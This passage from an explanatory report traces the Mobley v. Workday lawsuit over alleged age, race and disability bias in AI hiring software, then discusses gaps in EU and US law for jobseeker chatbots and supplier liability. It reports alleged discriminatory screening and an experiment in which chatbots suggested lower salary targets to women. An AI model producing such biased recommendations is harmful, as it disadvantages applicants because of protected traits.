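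**Can the supplier be liable?** Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the lawsuit in January 2024 but let Mobley amend it. That July she accepted his argument that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers. US discrimination laws cover an employer's agents, and she reasoned that employers can't avoid liability by delegating hiring functions to someone else. She rejected his claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it intended to discriminate.

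The judge said the maker of a spreadsheet, for example, wouldn't be liable if an employer used it to sort applicants by age and then refused to interview the older ones. The plaintiffs say Workday's software does more, because it recommends some candidates over others.

Mobley's many rejections helped the case survive, but they prove little by themselves. Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. Nobody knows Mobley's real chance of an offer for each job. If every application independently had the average chance, the probability of getting no offers from 100 applications would be about 0.04%, but with a 2% chance per application it would be 13%.

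In May 2025, Judge Lin provisionally let the age discrimination claim against Workday proceed as a nationwide collective action, which people must choose to join. It covers applicants aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since September 24, 2020, and whom its AI did not recommend. A "low" skills match could count as a denied recommendation, but she left open whether a "fair" or "good" match would. Workday objected to the scale of the collective, saying employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in that period. Lin replied that allegedly widespread discrimination was no reason to withhold notice from potential members.

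Applicants couldn't easily tell whether they qualified to join the case, because they didn't know which employers had turned on the AI features. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Re Opt-In Plan* (2025) set up a three-stage process. Applicants would first list the employers they had applied to, and an outside administrator would then check those names against a list from Workday. After applicants joined, the lawyers would ask the employers how the software had rated each applicant.

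The plaintiffs had to pay for the notice and advertise it on social media, not on Workday's platform. They must eventually prove that the software did not recommend the people who joined. The deadline to join was March 7, 2026, according to *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software*, a press release by the plaintiffs' lawyers, Winston Cooks. More than 15,000 people joined.

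In March 2026, Judge Lin ruled that job applicants as well as employees can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. Two federal appeals courts in other parts of the country had decided otherwise. In July, a judge refused to let Workday appeal the issue immediately, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026).

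Under a May ruling on evidence, Workday may be able to withhold bias tests that its lawyers commissioned, but not the underlying facts about how its tools performed. The plaintiffs might then have to repeat an analysis the company has already done.

On June 22, Judge Lin allowed claims against Workday under California's employment discrimination law, even for people who live and apply for jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. She also followed an earlier California Supreme Court decision in ruling that a supplier can be directly liable under that law for its own part in hiring, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*.

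In the same ruling, the court let one plaintiff, who has asthma and has survived cancer, argue that the software treats signs of medical leave as a proxy for disability. The court removed a claim about Asian American applicants and an argument about Workday's own hiring because the plaintiffs had added them without permission.

Workday denies that its tools discriminate. The company told HR Dive that they use only job qualifications and that its customers control hiring. Using only qualifications doesn't rule out disparate impact, because qualifications can contain proxies for protected traits. The customers' control matters more, since an employer that ignores the ratings can't have rejected anyone because of them.

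In September, the plaintiffs asked to bring broader claims of race, sex, age and disability discrimination as a class action. Workday opposed this on November 10 and asked the judge to break up the age collective, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The company argues that the three challenged tools are too different to judge together and that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of the people who joined.

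Workday also says the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on a challenged feature and nearly 500 that had not, which weakens any inference about the software from their rejections. But because most applications fail anyway, a few people's application histories would look much the same even if the software reduced older people's chances by a fifth. A better test would compare ratings by age, but Workday points out that the plaintiffs' expert had no age data to do this.

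Judge Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) notes that few similar lawsuits exist, partly because applicants often don't know that an employer used AI. The Eightfold case could ease that problem if the court decides that consumer-reporting law entitles applicants to see their scores.

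### Where the laws leave gaps

**Tools that jobseekers use themselves.** When the shop worker asks a general chatbot to list their skills or suggest a salary, no employer is making a decision. The EU AI Act's duties for deployers don't apply to people using AI for personal purposes, and the chatbot's provider may not have intended it for recruitment. The US laws on automated hiring mostly don't apply either. If the chatbot recommends a lower salary target to a woman, as models did in Born and colleagues' experiment, she would have to rely on general consumer or discrimination law. In Europe, she could also use the GDPR to request the data the provider holds about her.

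**Course suggestions.** The Illinois and Connecticut rules cover employers' decisions about training, so they could apply if an employer used skill profiles to choose whom to train. They probably don't cover a public website that never suggests a course for supervisors to a shop worker. US federal law covers employment agencies, including their job referrals. Judge Lin found that Workday wasn't an employment agency, but a career service that refers people to employers might be.

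**Suppliers and employers.** One company may supply the extractor, another the ranking model and a third the language model behind both. Under the EU AI Act, the provider of the complete high-risk system is mainly responsible, and its suppliers must give it the information it needs. An employer can become the provider by changing a system's purpose, for instance by setting up a general chatbot to rank applicants. It would then take on the provider's duties, which few employers could meet alone.

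In the United States, contracts can shift much of the cost of legal liability to employers. Epstein Becker Green warns employers about agreements that limit the supplier's liability to the subscription fee and include no promise of legal compliance.

Neither the spreadsheet comparison nor the rulings in *Mobley* so far settle who would be responsible when an employer's rule and a supplier's mistake together remove a qualified applicant. Suppose an employer requires the skill "train employees" and sets the software to remove everyone without it. The employer chose that rule, so Workday could argue that its software only carried out the employer's instructions. But if the extractor missed "trained new staff" in the shop worker's résumé, the rule removed a qualified person because of the supplier's mistake.
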